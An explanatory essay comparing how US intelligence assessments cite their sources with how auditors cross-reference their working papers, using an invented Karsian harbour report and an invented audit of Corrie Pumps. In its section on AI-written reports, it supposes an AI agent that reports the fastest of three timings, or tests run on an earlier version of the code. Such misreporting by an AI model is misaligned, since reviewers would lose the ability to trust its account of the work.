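# Sourcing standards in intelligence analysis and auditors' cross-referenced working papers

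## Reports that must show their evidence

An intelligence assessment is a written judgment on a question that matters to a government and that nobody can look up, such as how close a foreign state is to building a certain missile. An audit report is an independent accountant's opinion on whether a company's published accounts fairly present its finances. Readers of both have to act on work they did not do and could not easily repeat, so each profession has developed ways to tie a report's statements to the evidence behind them. Intelligence analysts rely mostly on numbered citations and short descriptions of their sources. Auditors put tick marks (small symbols that each stand for a particular check) beside figures and write cross-references into their working papers, which record what they did and found.

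Three terms recur in both cases. The finished report is the document the reader receives. The support file is the organised evidence behind it. A link points from a statement or figure in the finished report to the item of evidence that supports it. Footnotes and index codes typed next to totals are both links.

An accounting firm must assemble the evidence supporting an audit in a file and keep it for seven years. An intelligence analyst's evidence is more scattered because the cited reports stay in the databases of the agencies that issued them. The analyst's own agency must keep a separate record only of sources that might change or disappear, such as a web page or a phone conversation.

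### Who writes, reads and checks

In the United States, analysts at the CIA and other intelligence agencies write assessments for officials, from the president down to military staffs. They draw on secret reports, diplomatic cables and public material. The agency's own reviewers go over a draft before it is sent outside the agency.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies, shares responsibility for later checks with the agencies themselves. Under ODNI's directive on analytic standards, *ICD 203*, every agency must run a programme that evaluates its products against those standards, and an official called the Analytic Ombuds handles complaints of bias or political slant.

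Most of this system dates from the 2000s. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons, several inquiries mainly blamed the intelligence agencies, according to *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, a paper on whether the resulting standards are adequate. Congress responded in 2004 with a law requiring ODNI to make someone responsible for the quality of finished intelligence. ODNI issued the standards in 2007, revised them in 2015 and approved them again in June 2023, according to its *IC Analytic Standards*. An amendment to ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) now requires analysts to take training on the standards every year.

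An official who doubts an assessment can question the analyst, but cannot interview the informant in a foreign ministry or intercept last month's call again. Often the official is not even allowed to see the raw report, for reasons of secrecy.

In an audit, by contrast, the company's managers prepare the financial statements, and an outside accounting firm tests them and gives its opinion. The company publishes the statements and the opinion together for current and prospective shareholders and lenders. Inside the firm, junior staff do much of the detailed testing, supervisors and the partner in charge review it, and a reviewer from outside the team checks the main conclusions before the firm issues its opinion. Inspectors may examine the file afterwards, either from the firm itself or from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the regulator Congress set up in 2002 after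 the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies.

*AS 1215*, the PCAOB's rule on audit documentation, requires a file that lets an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the job understand what the team did, found and concluded. The file must also show who did each piece of work, who reviewed it and when. In one of the rule's examples, a team testing a sample of sales invoices can note that it started with invoice number 452 in the sales journal for October to December and took every fortieth one after that. With this note and the company's books, a stranger could pull the same invoices. An investor has neither the note nor the books, and no right to demand them. Even with both, repeating an audit would take a trained team weeks or months, which would make no sense for someone deciding whether to buy a few hundred shares.

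### Four checks on a link

A reader who comes to a link can ask four separate questions about it:

1. Existence: does the cited item exist?
2. Support: does it support the statement?
3. Reliability: is the item itself reliable?
4. Completeness: did the writer leave out contrary evidence?

Suppose a couple selling their house write in the brochure that the roof is sound, and cite a surveyor's report from March. The report exists, and in it a well-qualified surveyor with no stake in the sale concluded that the roof was sound. The brochure therefore passes on existence, support and reliability. But in April the couple hired a second surveyor, who found rot in the rafters, and they left his report out of the brochure. The brochure fails on completeness, because a buyer could check every source it cites without learning about the rot.

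Anyone who can open a cited item can begin to check its existence, support and reliability. Confirming that a document exists may take seconds, while deciding whether it supports a sentence takes reading and some judgment, and deciding whether to trust it takes knowledge of where it came from. Completeness concerns the items that the report doesn't link to, so a checker needs either the rest of the support file or enough knowledge of the subject to notice that something is missing. Even the whole file may not be enough, since a dishonest or hurried writer can leave an awkward item out of it too.

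Both professions have rules on all four, though the rules are not equally firm. ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, a directive that covers designated types of assessment, requires each citation to have an identifier that leads unambiguously to one source. The source's relevance should be plain to a reader who opens it, or else the analyst has to explain it. A short description should set out whatever affects the source's quality, such as its access to the facts or a possible motive to mislead. Conflicts between sources belong in an overall summary of the sourcing, which ODNI "strongly encouraged" but did not require.

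The PCAOB is stricter on this point. If an auditor finds information that contradicts the final conclusion on a significant matter, the auditor must include it in the file and record how the team responded. An auditor in the couple's position would have had to include the April survey. However, this requirement covers only the file, which investors never see.

### Who sees the evidence

The two practices differ mainly in who sees the links to the evidence. Readers of an intelligence assessment see the links, though often not what they lead to. Investors see the auditor's opinion and the company's financial statements, but only the auditor's colleagues and inspectors see the links.

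An official reading an assessment can learn from the endnotes who issued a cited report and when, and perhaps that the informant had the story second-hand. These details are useful even if the official never consults the report itself. An agency may trim an endnote so that it is no more secret than the text it belongs to, provided that enough remains to find the source "in an appropriately authorized system". A reader without access to that system can't consult the source. Agencies remove the sourcing from an assessment before they publish it, so a member of the public who reads it is in much the same position as an investor reading an audit opinion.

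The PCAOB's examples of people who might review an audit file include the team's own supervisors, quality reviewers, a successor auditor, inspectors, and advisers to the company's audit committee or to a party in an acquisition. Ordinary shareholders are not among them, so an investor can rely only on the belief that somebody competent has looked at the file, or might.

This probably changes what keeps the writer careful. An analyst may face a reader who knows the subject and checks a citation the same afternoon, whereas an auditor faces a colleague's review that week and possibly an inspector the next year. The rules don't show how often officials open a cited source. If they rarely do, the endnotes may restrain the analyst less than one would expect, and reviewers inside the agency may matter more.

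### Reports that AI systems write

An AI-written technical report is an AI system's account of engineering or research work that it or another system did. In a typical case, a programmer asks an AI agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files by itself, to speed up a slow data loader. An hour later the agent sends back half a page saying that it has rewritten the loader, all 212 tests pass, and loading takes 9 seconds instead of 40.

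Two kinds of record lie behind that half page. One is the code diff, a line-by-line record of what a change to a program added and removed. The other is the run log, the record a computer system keeps, as it works, of the commands it ran and the results it got. The four checks carry over without much strain:

- Does the log contain a test run at all?
- Did all 212 tests pass in it, and did the agent run them on the final version of the code or on an earlier one?
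- Was the computer busy with something else during either timing, so that the comparison is worthless?
- Did the agent time the new loader three times, get 31, 28 and 9 seconds, and report the 9?

The volume of such work has grown very fast. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set out to track how much of its AI research and development is done by AI. Claude "leads" 26% of it, up from 1% in March 2026, Soni (2026) reported for Reuters in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Claude did not act fully autonomously in any of the work Anthropic measured.

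People read accounts of AI agents' work because there is too much of it to follow step by step while doing their own jobs. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August agents in the company's research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human labour. Besides coding, OpenAI's researchers hand over more of the analysis and writing up than they did in January. But more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention.

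Anthropic describes a similar shift in *When AI builds itself*. Its engineers now mostly direct and review code that Claude writes, and the company expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it. An automated Claude reviewer already reads proposed changes before they are added to the codebase.

Code review has become a bottleneck outside the laboratories. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records of 300 million work events at 718 firms to compare firms that adopted AI tools at different times. After firms took up AI agents, programmers produced more code, but reviewers took longer, commented more and sent a larger share of changes back for revision. Reading the diff can take an afternoon and reading the agent's summary a minute, so it is easy to see why a reviewer would be tempted to read only the summary,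 but none of these studies counted how often that happens.

Confidentiality is usually the obstacle for readers outside the company, as it is with an audit. In the autumn of 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR examined internal evidence at Anthropic to judge how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its broadest conclusions freely in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because, it said, the evidence could help competitors. METR was roughly in the position of an audit inspector, and its readers in that of investors. Unlike readers of an audit opinion, however, they got a table showing which important evidence METR could discuss and which it could not.

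### What kinds of evidence there are

Written rules are the easiest evidence to find on whether these practices keep writers honest, but they show only what their drafters intended. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* identifies three assumptions behind the intelligence standards: that people can apply them consistently, that they capture the main elements of good reasoning, and that good reasoning leads to more accurate judgments. Any of these assumptions could be false even if every agency complied fully with the standards. Economic theory can help explain when a writer has a reason to be truthful, given assumptions about what the reader can check and the consequences of lying.

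Researchers run experiments to find out whether a rule changes behaviour. They might give two groups of analysts the same report with different reliability ratings and compare their judgments. They can then attribute any difference between the groups to the ratings. These experiments are artificial, though, because the material is often invented and nobody's career depends on the answer.

Researchers can use surveys to ask working professionals about behavior that would be unethical to stage in an experiment, such as premature sign-off, which means marking an audit step as done when it was skipped or left unfinished. Surveys record only what people will admit to, and even anonymous respondents have good reason to understate misconduct, so the resulting figures are better read as minimums.

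Inspections examine real audit files and have real consequences, and they come closest to showing how often files fall short. Inspectors commonly choose audits they consider risky, however, so the failure rate among inspected files does not represent the rate among all files. A thin file also shows only that the auditor cannot support the audit opinion, which may still be correct.

Investigations of known failures provide the most detail. Investigators can use emails, testimony and sometimes the altered documents themselves to reconstruct who knew what and where the link between a claim and its evidence broke. But these investigations cover only the few failures that came to light, so they cannot show how common the underlying fault is.

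## How a US intelligence report cites its sources

In the 2004 intelligence reform law, Congress called for finished intelligence to meet "the standards of proper analytic tradecraft", as quoted by ODNI. Tradecraft means an analyst's working methods. ODNI first issued Directive 203, on the quality of analysis in general, in June 2007 and Directive 206, on how to cite and describe sources, that October. It replaced both in January 2015.

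Directive 206 seems to have stayed the same since then. The Federation of American Scientists' list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, has entries up to March 2025 but shows no version of Directive 206 later than 22 January 2015. The list may omit a small change, since it also omits the amendments to Directive 203. ODNI's official list, also titled *Intelligence Community Directives*, still included Directive 206 when ODNI archived the page, but ODNI noted there that its policies were under review "for compliance with Executive direction".

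The directive applies only to types of report that agencies nominate each year and ODNI puts on a central list. An agency can ask ODNI in writing to exempt a type of report if it expects urgent operational needs to prevent compliance.

### An invented assessment

Suppose that in October 2026 a CIA analyst writes two sentences about the harbour at Tolm, in the invented country of Karsia:

> Karsia has deepened the harbour at Tolm from 7 metres to 12 since March, according to a port engineer who saw the depth survey and whose earlier reports were accurate.¹ Assuming that the port expects no larger cargo ships, the navy will probably base submarines there by the end of 2027, since no ship on the port's published schedule needs more than 6 metres of water.¹ ²

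A short statement on the sourcing as a whole comes next:

> The engineer's report matters most to the forecast. The engineer has good access to the port's records but none to the navy's plans, and no other source confirms the new depth. The *Tolm Gazette* reported in June that the port was preparing for grain ships.³ The article deserves little weight because it names no source and the port's schedule lists no grain ships.

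The endnotes use S for Secret and U for unclassified:

> 1. (S) CIA, report 4417-26, "Dredging at Tolm" (S), 9 September 2026, page 2. Information used: S. Whole report: S.
> 2. (U) Port of Tolm, "Berth schedule" (U), saved copy 208, posted 1 September 2026. Information used: U. Whole page: U. The schedule lists merchant ships with bookings up to March 2027 and leaves out naval vessels.
> 3. (U) *Tolm Gazette*, "Port to take grain ships" (U), saved copy 209, 14 June 2026, page 4. Information used: U. Whole article: U.

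### When a statement needs an endnote

These numbered endnotes are formally called source reference citations. ODNI requires one whenever the text cites a source directly or a specific part of the analysis depends on a source. Judgments, estimates, alternative hypotheses and levels of confidence all count as parts of the analysis. In the Tolm report, the first endnote is compulsory because the text cites a source directly with the words "according to". The forecast in the second sentence doesn't name the engineer, but it needs endnotes 1 and 2 because it depends on both the depth of the harbour and the schedule.

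An endnote has up to nine elements. Several are standard bibliographic details, such as the issuing body, title, date, page number and identifier (here 4417-26). Most of the rest are classification markings for the endnote itself, the title, the information used and the whole source document. The last two can differ, since a Secret report may contain an unclassified paragraph. The ninth element is the source descriptor, which the analyst can omit if it is already in the main text. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, compares the formatting rules for endnotes with *The Chicago Manual of Style*, the American publishers' handbook, and criticizes how much less guidance analysts get on charts and digital displays.

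Analysts should cite the most original source that presents the information in a form they can use. Suppose a US naval attaché had heard about the new depth from the same engineer and put it in a diplomatic cable. An analyst who cited both the cable and the CIA report would wrongly suggest that a second person had confirmed the figure. The condition about usable form presumably covers cases such as a recording in Karsian, where the analyst has to work from someone else's translation.

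An official with the right clearance could use endnote 1 to find the CIA report, turn to page 2 and check whether the engineer gave a depth of 12 metres. This would expose an invented report or a misread number. The forecast is harder to check because neither of its sources mentions submarines. The official has to decide whether a deep harbour and a schedule full of small ships make a submarine base probable, and the endnotes help only by showing what evidence the analyst had.

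The 2015 directive commits the agencies to a system that would give readers with the right digital credentials direct access to cited material. It sets no deadline beyond "as soon as practicable". ODNI also wants sourcing information in a form that lets the agencies assess which sources analysts use and how useful those sources are.

### Background reading

Analysts usually read a lot of background material that doesn't support any particular statement, such as a history of Karsia's ports. This material can't go in the numbered endnotes unless the text cites it directly. ODNI instead allows an optional list of appended reference citations after the endnotes, where analysts can also credit outside experts they consulted. Analysts must briefly explain why each entry is included.

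Analysts may not add entries to this list solely to show how extensive their research was. If the Tolm analyst read forty articles about the port and used one, the other thirty-nine do not belong in the report. A long list makes it harder to find the sources that matter. Pangea Research's *Show Your Work*, a guide for analysts inside and outside government, describes an investigator who lists thirty sources when the conclusion was based on only five, leaving the client to work out which five.

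The ban makes it harder for an official to notice gaps in the analyst's research. A full list of what the analyst had read could reveal, for instance, that nobody had looked at the local press. Without one, the official depends on the analyst to mention contrary material and to admit what nobody looked for.

### Describing the quality of the sources

In the first Tolm sentence, the source descriptor is the phrase about an engineer who saw the survey and whose earlier reports were accurate. ODNI prefers the descriptor to be in the main text, where a hurried reader is more likely to see it. The analyst writes it in words, whereas some other systems use a letter and a number. A descriptor can cover the source's access, motives and expertise, the age of the information, and the chance that a foreign government is hiding or faking something. An analyst also needs one when the information is much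 older than the document that contains it, for example when a report issued last week describes a harbour that somebody saw two years ago.

The descriptor in endnote 2 is useful because it shows that bookings run only to March 2027. Grain ships might arrive after that, so an attentive official would see that the schedule is weak evidence against the *Gazette*'s story.

For secret and diplomatic sources, the analyst must take the descriptor from the source report, and must flag and explain any substantial change. This makes it harder for an analyst to describe a contractor who had heard about the survey as an engineer who saw it. But the analyst also passes on any mistake the collecting agency made about its informant. If the engineer had invented the survey and the CIA had believed him, all three endnotes would still be correct. Analysts can write their own descriptors for most public sources.

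A source summary statement is an optional paragraph about a report's sourcing as a whole. It should explain which sources matter most to the main judgments, where they are weak, and where sources conflict, and mention any special expertise behind the assessment. ODNI considers the statement more important when a report is complex or cites many sources.

If the Tolm analyst had left the statement out, the official would have seen two correct endnotes without learning that a newspaper had given another reason for the dredging. Directive 203 provides some protection, because ODNI separately expects analysts to acknowledge significant information that counts against their judgments. But the analyst decides what is significant, and could have dismissed a short article in a local paper without mentioning it.

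### Separating information from judgment

Under Directive 203, analysts should distinguish the information they report from their own assumptions and judgments. ODNI defines an assumption as a supposition that frames or supports an argument, and a judgment as a conclusion drawn from information, analysis and assumptions. The first Tolm sentence reports what the engineer told the CIA. The second combines an assumption about cargo ships, a judgment about submarines and a fact from the schedule.

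Analysts should state an assumption openly when an argument depends on it or when it fills an important gap in the information. The assumption about cargo ships meets both conditions. Analysts should also explain what would follow if the assumption were wrong and, where appropriate, name signs that would change the judgment. The Tolm analyst could name such a sign by adding one sentence: "If the port begins building grain silos, a submarine base will look much less likely."

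Stating the assumption makes it easier to check whether the evidence supports the forecast. An official who read the CIA report and the schedule would find nothing about submarines in either, and might think the analyst had another source. If the assumption is stated, the official can see how the analyst got from a deep harbour to a naval base, and can disagree.

Analysts must express likelihood with terms from a set scale, on which "probably" and "likely" both mean a chance of 55 to 80 per cent. Confidence is separate from likelihood and depends on the evidence and reasoning behind a judgment. Analysts may not combine the two in one sentence, so "we have moderate confidence that the navy will probably base submarines there" would break the rule. ODNI uses "must" for these two rules but "should" for most of the standards on sources and assumptions.

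### How long the evidence lasts

Because the port could change its web page at any time, the CIA must save a copy. ODNI requires agencies to keep such records, including those of briefings and chat sessions, for at least a year. If a report specifies how long its judgments will remain valid, the agency must keep the records for that period or for five years, whichever is shorter. Such reports include National Intelligence Estimates, which are the agencies' joint assessments on major questions, like the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons.

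If the Tolm report specifies no such period, the CIA could delete its copy of the schedule in October 2027, two months before anyone could know whether the forecast was right. The agency has to keep the report and its endnotes as a document of record, so it could easily still have endnote 2 after deleting the only copy of the page the note cites. If no submarines came, someone trying to find out why in 2028 would then be unable to check the note against its source.

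When a crisis leaves no time to write endnotes, the agency can send out the report without full sourcing, but it must reissue it with the sourcing as soon as it can and within 30 days. An official may have acted on the report weeks earlier, but an analyst who knows that the endnotes are due still has some reason to be careful with the first version.

Agencies may also produce less secret versions of a report for a wider group of officials. These should keep their sourcing, except where secrecy requires changing or removing it. But if the CIA published the Tolm assessment, it would have to remove all three endnotes, even those for the newspaper and the port's web page, which anybody could look up. The rule on public versions has no exception for unclassified sources.

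### Citing AI tools and repackaged data

Directive 206 gives little guidance on citing a commercial database or the output of an AI program. ODNI addressed both in a more detailed standard, ICS 206-01, which it signed on 2 December 2024. According to Federal News Network, this replaced a 2017 standard that ODNI had not made public. Bob Wilkinson, a retired Army intelligence officer who trains analysts, told the outlet that the new standard also applies to assessments that combine open and secret sources, as the Tolm report does.

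The standard covers publicly available information, such as a news article, and commercially available information, such as a satellite photograph that a company sells. It also covers open-source intelligence, which analysts derive entirely from such material to answer an intelligence question. Public information includes anything "available to the public by subscription or purchase", so a reader may have to pay for some public sources too. Pangea Research draws a sharper line in a guide that quotes the standard at length, and argues that the distinction matters because a reader can look up a public source but may have to pay to see a commercial one.

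According to Pangea Research, a full open-source assessment needs to describe the quality of its sources, while a daily digest of press reports mainly needs to identify where each item came from.

When a data provider is not the original source, the citation should state who created or owns the data, where it is held and what anyone has changed or added. Suppose the Tolm analyst had taken the schedule from a commercial shipping service instead of from the port. The service might have copied the port's page and added its own estimates where the port gave no figure for the depth of water a ship needs. The statement that no ship needs more than 6 metres would then rest partly on the service's estimates. The citation should name the port as the original source and mention those estimates. But Pangea Research points out that some providers do not disclose where their data comes from, in which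 case the analyst can pass on only what is known.

The 2024 standard added rules for AI programs, which the 2017 version did not mention. The rules cover machine learning, computer vision (programs that identify objects in images) and generative AI (programs that produce text or images). According to Zubic's *ICS 206–01*, a checklist for open-source analysts, a citation should record the tool's name, how well it performs, where its training data came from, and the model's version and relevant settings.

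These details are most useful when the program has a narrow task. Suppose a computer-vision program found 20 dredgers in satellite photographs of Tolm, and the citation gave its precision as 90 per cent, meaning that nine in ten of the objects it labels as dredgers are dredgers. An official could work out that about two of the 20 were probably something else, but would need the photographs to tell which. The program's recall, the share of real dredgers that it finds, would help the official estimate how many it had missed. If the developers had measured precision on clear summer images of large ports, the figure might be too high for Tolm in winter.

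Giving a useful error rate is harder for a program that will write about anything. Mason's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*, an article for the data company Babel Street, reproduces the standard's sample descriptor for generative AI. In the sample, the analyst names a fictional platform, TalkXYZ, and gives the full prompt, which asks for a formal report on Beijing and its history with citations from *National Geographic*.

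An official who has the prompt can see what the analyst asked for and whether the question was slanted. Running the prompt again is a poor check, because a different model version or different settings can produce a different report, and an identical report could contain the same mistakes. The descriptor also doesn't show whether the *National Geographic* articles exist or support what the program wrote, so somebody has to open them. Directive 206 seems to require the analyst to do this anyway, because it has a rule on citing the most original usable source. If a fact about Beijing comes from an article, the analyst should cite the article, and cite the AI program only for what it contributed, such as a translation.

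According to Pangea Research, the standard treats AI tools as sources. Pangea compares a model's training data to a human informant's access, and the model's accuracy rate to the informant's reliability. The comparison works better for accuracy than for access. The CIA can explain that the engineer knew the depth of the harbour because he saw the survey, but a description of a model's training data will seldom show whether the model had any basis for a particular sentence.

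ICS 206-01 covers public and commercial material, so it is less clear what an analyst should record after using an AI model to summarise a hundred secret cables. Directive 206 requires agencies to tell ODNI about new kinds of source that do not fit the usual endnote, and ODNI can then consider writing a standard for them. The opinion piece in The Cipher Brief calls for sourcing standards to cover the data that analysts give to AI tools, the prompts they use and their reasons for choosing a model. It acknowledges that ODNI's recent directive on AI partly does this, but argues that the requirements should be built into the tools. At present, an official can assess an AI tool's part in a report only if the analyst mentions using one.

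## How auditors tie figures and statements to working papers

An audit file must hold much more detail than an intelligence analyst's endnotes, because one line in a company's accounts may sum up thousands of sales. Auditors therefore arrange their working papers in layers, so that each sheet shows the detail behind a figure on the sheet above it. They once used paper binders and now mostly use software, but the layout is much the same.

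### From the balance sheet to a bank statement

Suppose a company called Corrie Pumps reports receivables of $4.82 million at 31 December 2025. Receivables are money customers owe for goods they already have. Corrie's customers owe $4.95 million, and the company subtracts an allowance of $0.13 million for debts it doesn't expect to collect.

The auditors give every sheet an index code. Firms choose their own codes, but here A-1 is the balance sheet and everything about receivables starts with C. Sheet C itself is the lead schedule, the summary sheet for that line of the accounts:

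| Sheet C: receivables at 31 December 2025 | Amount | Cross-reference |
|---|---|---|
| Owed by customers | $4,950,000 | C-1 |
| Allowance for debts unlikely to be paid | −$130,000 | C-3 |
| Receivables in the accounts | $4,820,000 (f) | A-1 |

Prepared: R.O., 26 January 2026. Reviewed: M.T., 4 February 2026.

A real lead schedule would usually have extra columns for last year's figures and for any corrections the auditors proposed.

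Behind the lead schedule are the supporting schedules. C-1 lists every customer's balance and adds up to $4,950,000, while C-3 shows how the company worked out the allowance. On C-2 the auditors list the customers they asked to confirm what they owed. One of its lines reads:

| Customer | Corrie's ledger | Customer's reply | Difference | Cross-reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denholm Hardware | $218,900 (L) | $212,400 (R) | $6,500 (B) | C-2.7, C-2.8 |

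The letters in brackets are tick marks, and the auditors explain them in a key:

- f: I added up the column and got this total.
- L: This matches the customer's account in Corrie's ledger.
- R: This matches the customer's signed reply.
- B: Corrie's bank received this amount after 31 December.

Sheet C-2.7 is Denholm's reply, and C-2.8 is a page of Corrie's January bank statement. Denholm mailed a cheque for $6,500 on 30 December and deducted it from what it owed Corrie the same day. Corrie banked the cheque on 5 January and deducted it from Denholm's account that day. Corrie's ledger was therefore right at 31 December, and the accounts need no correction.

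If the bank had received the money on 29 December, the ledger would have overstated Denholm's debt at the year end. R.O. would then have to ask whether a clerk had missed one payment or Corrie regularly recorded payments late. The PCAOB's *AS 2310*, the standard on confirmations, requires an auditor to work out whether such a difference indicates an error in the accounts, a weakness in the company's controls, or both.

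### Reading the marks

Tick marks save space because an auditor who compares eighty balances with the ledger can write L beside each one and explain the mark once. But the key has to define each mark specifically. If R.O. had defined L as "checked", a reviewer wouldn't know whether she had compared the figure with the ledger, an invoice or last year's file.

The cross-references run in both directions. Sheet C has the code C-1 beside the $4,950,000, and C-1 has the code C beside its total. Someone who doubts the balance sheet can follow the codes down to Denholm's reply. The codes also lead up from C-1, so anyone who corrects a balance there can correct the lead schedule and the balance sheet too.

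The upward codes can also expose evidence that nobody used. Suppose the file contains a letter in which a customer disputes a $90,000 bill, but the letter has no upward code. A reviewer following the links down from the balance sheet would never reach it, but one going through the file sheet by sheet would notice the missing code and could ask about it. Auditors therefore have a partial check on completeness that readers of numbered endnotes don't, although it works only if somebody put the letter in the file.

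Initials and dates show who is responsible for a sheet and in what order people worked on it. M.T. reviewed sheet C nine days after R.O. prepared it. If R.O. changed the allowance on 10 February and dated the change, anyone could see that M.T. had not reviewed the final version.

Initials alone are weak evidence that an auditor did the work. Audit teams work from a list of planned steps, called an audit programme, and staff initial each step when they finish it. In its reasons for the 2004 version of AS 1215, the documentation standard, the PCAOB wrote that a signed-off programme should generally not be the only record of a step. If an auditor has initialled "confirm large receivables", the file should also contain the customers' replies, because the initials would look the same if she had signed off before doing the work.

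### Which evidence counts for more

The Denholm line rests on a company ledger, a customer's letter and a bank statement, which do not deserve equal trust. The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the standard on audit evidence, has some general rules for ranking them:

- Evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is more reliable than evidence only from inside it.
- Evidence that the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence that arrives indirectly.
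- Original documents are more reliable than copies or scans.
- A company's own records are more reliable when it has effective controls over them.

Corrie's ledger ranks lowest here because the company wrote it and would look richer if customers owed more. Denholm is outside the company and has no obvious reason to exaggerate its debt. For receivables, the PCAOB expects auditors either to ask customers for confirmation or to inspect records kept by a knowledgeable outsider directly. If experience suggests that neither is feasible, auditors can use indirect evidence, such as shipping documents and later payments, but they have to record why.

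A confirmation's reliability depends on how the auditor obtains it. R.O. has to choose the customers, send the requests and receive the replies herself. If Denholm sends its reply to Corrie by mistake, R.O. should ask Denholm to resend it directly to her. She should also be suspicious of a reply that is unsigned or comes from an unfamiliar address, and a phone call doesn't count as a reply.

Even a genuine reply may be careless, because a busy clerk at Denholm could sign a form that already shows $218,900 without looking anything up. The auditor can leave the amount blank and ask the customer to fill it in, which may produce more reliable evidence, but fewer customers may bother to answer.

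R.O. needs separate evidence for the $6,500 difference. Corrie's credit manager might well say, correctly, that Denholm's cheque was in the post, but the PCAOB does not accept answers from company staff as sufficient evidence by themselves. R.O. therefore looks for the payment on the bank statement.

The bank statement comes from outside the company, but Corrie sent it to her as a PDF and could have edited it. A new rule requires auditors to find out where the company got such a file and how it handled it, and then to test either whether the company changed the file or whether its controls would have prevented changes. According to the PCAOB (2025), the rule applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so it covers Corrie's 2026 accounts but not those for 2025. R.O. could still do a simple test by watching Corrie's accountant log in to the bank's website and find the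 payment there.

Evidence can be reliable but irrelevant to the figure it is meant to support. A customer close to bankruptcy could truthfully confirm that it owes $212,400 and never pay it. For the allowance on C-3, the auditors need to know how long bills have been overdue and which customers have paid since the year end, and fifty more confirmations wouldn't help much with that.

Denholm also accounts for only 4.4 per cent of what Corrie's customers owe. Suppose R.O. wrote to the twenty largest customers, who together owe $3.1 million, and found no errors. That would be good evidence about those balances, but the PCAOB does not let auditors project the results for hand-picked items onto the remaining balances. To draw a conclusion about the other $1.85 million, she could sample the smaller customers or use some other test.

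When two sources disagree, auditors must do the work needed to resolve the conflict and consider whether it affects other parts of the audit. Intelligence analysts often can't do that work. The analyst who wrote about the harbour at Tolm could report that a newspaper contradicted the engineer's story, but couldn't realistically ask the port for its bank statements.

### What a stranger should be able to work out

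AS 1215 requires a file that an experienced auditor with no connection to the job could understand. The PCAOB adapted this requirement from the rules of the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO's auditors had long reviewed audits they had not worked on, so they needed files that outsiders could understand.

Some commenters on the PCAOB's draft wanted "experienced" to mean a partner with many years in the job. That would have made the test easier to pass, since such a partner can guess what a working paper means even when it lacks detail. The PCAOB instead defined the term as someone who has a reasonable understanding of auditing and has studied the company's industry and its accounting issues.

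Paragraph .10 of the standard covers how auditors record which items they tested. They can list the items individually, for example by cheque number. If they tested everything above a certain amount, they can instead describe the rule and the records they applied it to. The PCAOB's example is all cheques over $10,000 in October's payments journal. For important contracts, auditors need to keep copies or extracts in the file.

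R.O. could therefore name her twenty customers on C-2 or write "every customer on C-1 owing more than $90,000". The second is more useful to a sceptical reviewer, who could apply the rule to C-1 and see whether she had left out an awkward customer. A list of names wouldn't show why she chose them.

Auditors should write more when the risk of error is higher or more judgment is involved. The allowance is far smaller than the total that customers owe, but it may need a longer explanation because it depends on a guess about the future. Anyone can check the addition in C-1, but a reader from outside the team can't follow C-3 without knowing why the team accepted $130,000 as enough.

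The auditors must also produce a completion document, which identifies all the significant findings and either explains them or cross-references the sheets that do. It has to cover disagreements within the team about final conclusions on significant matters, and how the team resolved them. If R.O. believed the allowance should be $400,000 and the partner accepted $130,000, the file should contain R.O.'s objection and the partner's reason for overruling it.

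### What the file can leave out

The PCAOB allows an exception to the duty in paragraph .08 to keep contradictory information. The team does not have to keep information that first appears contradictory but turns out to be wrong or incomplete, provided that the team has resolved the problem by getting complete and correct information. For example, if a customer confirmed a debt of $31,000, then wrote the next day to say that the clerk had dropped a zero and the figure was $310,000, the team would not have to keep the first letter.

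Without this exception, files would fill up with other people's typing errors. But the team itself decides whether it has resolved a contradiction. If it decides too quickly and leaves the item out, an inspector may have no way of knowing the contradiction existed.

The PCAOB doesn't generally require auditors to keep superseded drafts or notes that reflect preliminary thinking either. M.T. might write "Why so low?" beside the allowance, and R.O. might answer by rewriting C-3. The final file could contain the improved sheet but not the question that prompted it, so a reader may see little of what the review achieved.

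### When the record is missing

Suppose an inspector opens the file in 2027 and finds the tick mark B on C-2 but no bank statement supporting it. R.O. remembers the page clearly, but under paragraph .09 her word is not enough. The team needs other persuasive evidence that it did the work, perhaps an email from January 2026 with the statement attached. R.O. can then explain what the email shows, because spoken explanations may clarify written evidence.

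The PCAOB had first proposed a stricter rule, based on a California law. Auditors who had no record of a piece of work would be presumed not to have done it unless they could prove otherwise. Auditors and others objected that courts might adopt the presumption in lawsuits. Some added that nobody could overcome it if spoken explanations didn't count as proof.

The PCAOB dropped the presumption but kept the limit on spoken explanations. It also changed the basic duty to document from "should" to "must". In its standards, "should" marks a duty that the PCAOB presumes to be mandatory, while "must" allows no exceptions. But it said auditors needn't write down every conversation, only inquiries important to a particular procedure.

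The rule exists because staff leave both the audit firm and the company, and those who remain forget, so it is hard to reconstruct a test months or years later. It is harsh on an honest auditor who looked at the bank statement but forgot to save it, because an inspector may be unable to tell that the auditor ever looked. But it gives auditors a strong reason to save the page while they have it.

### Closing the file

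The audit team must finish its testing and reviews before it releases its report. It then has a short period to put the file in order, after which nobody may delete anything. The PCAOB has cut this period from 45 days to 14. Firms that issued audit reports for more than 100 companies in 2024 had to comply first, for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2024. All other firms follow a year later.

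If Corrie's auditors released their report on 2 March 2026, a large firm would have had to close the file by 16 March and a smaller one by 16 April. For the 2026 accounts, firms of either size will have 14 days after releasing the report. The auditors must keep the file for seven years from the release date, in this case until March 2033.

The team can still add to a closed file, but each addition needs a date, the name of the person who prepared it and the reason for it. If R.O. finds the missing bank statement in her desk in May, she can add it with those details. An inspector will see that it was added late and can decide how much to trust it. R.O. may not replace the old C-2 with a tidier one, though some auditors have broken this rule and altered closed files. The shorter deadline leaves less time to tidy the file between the report and the file's closing.

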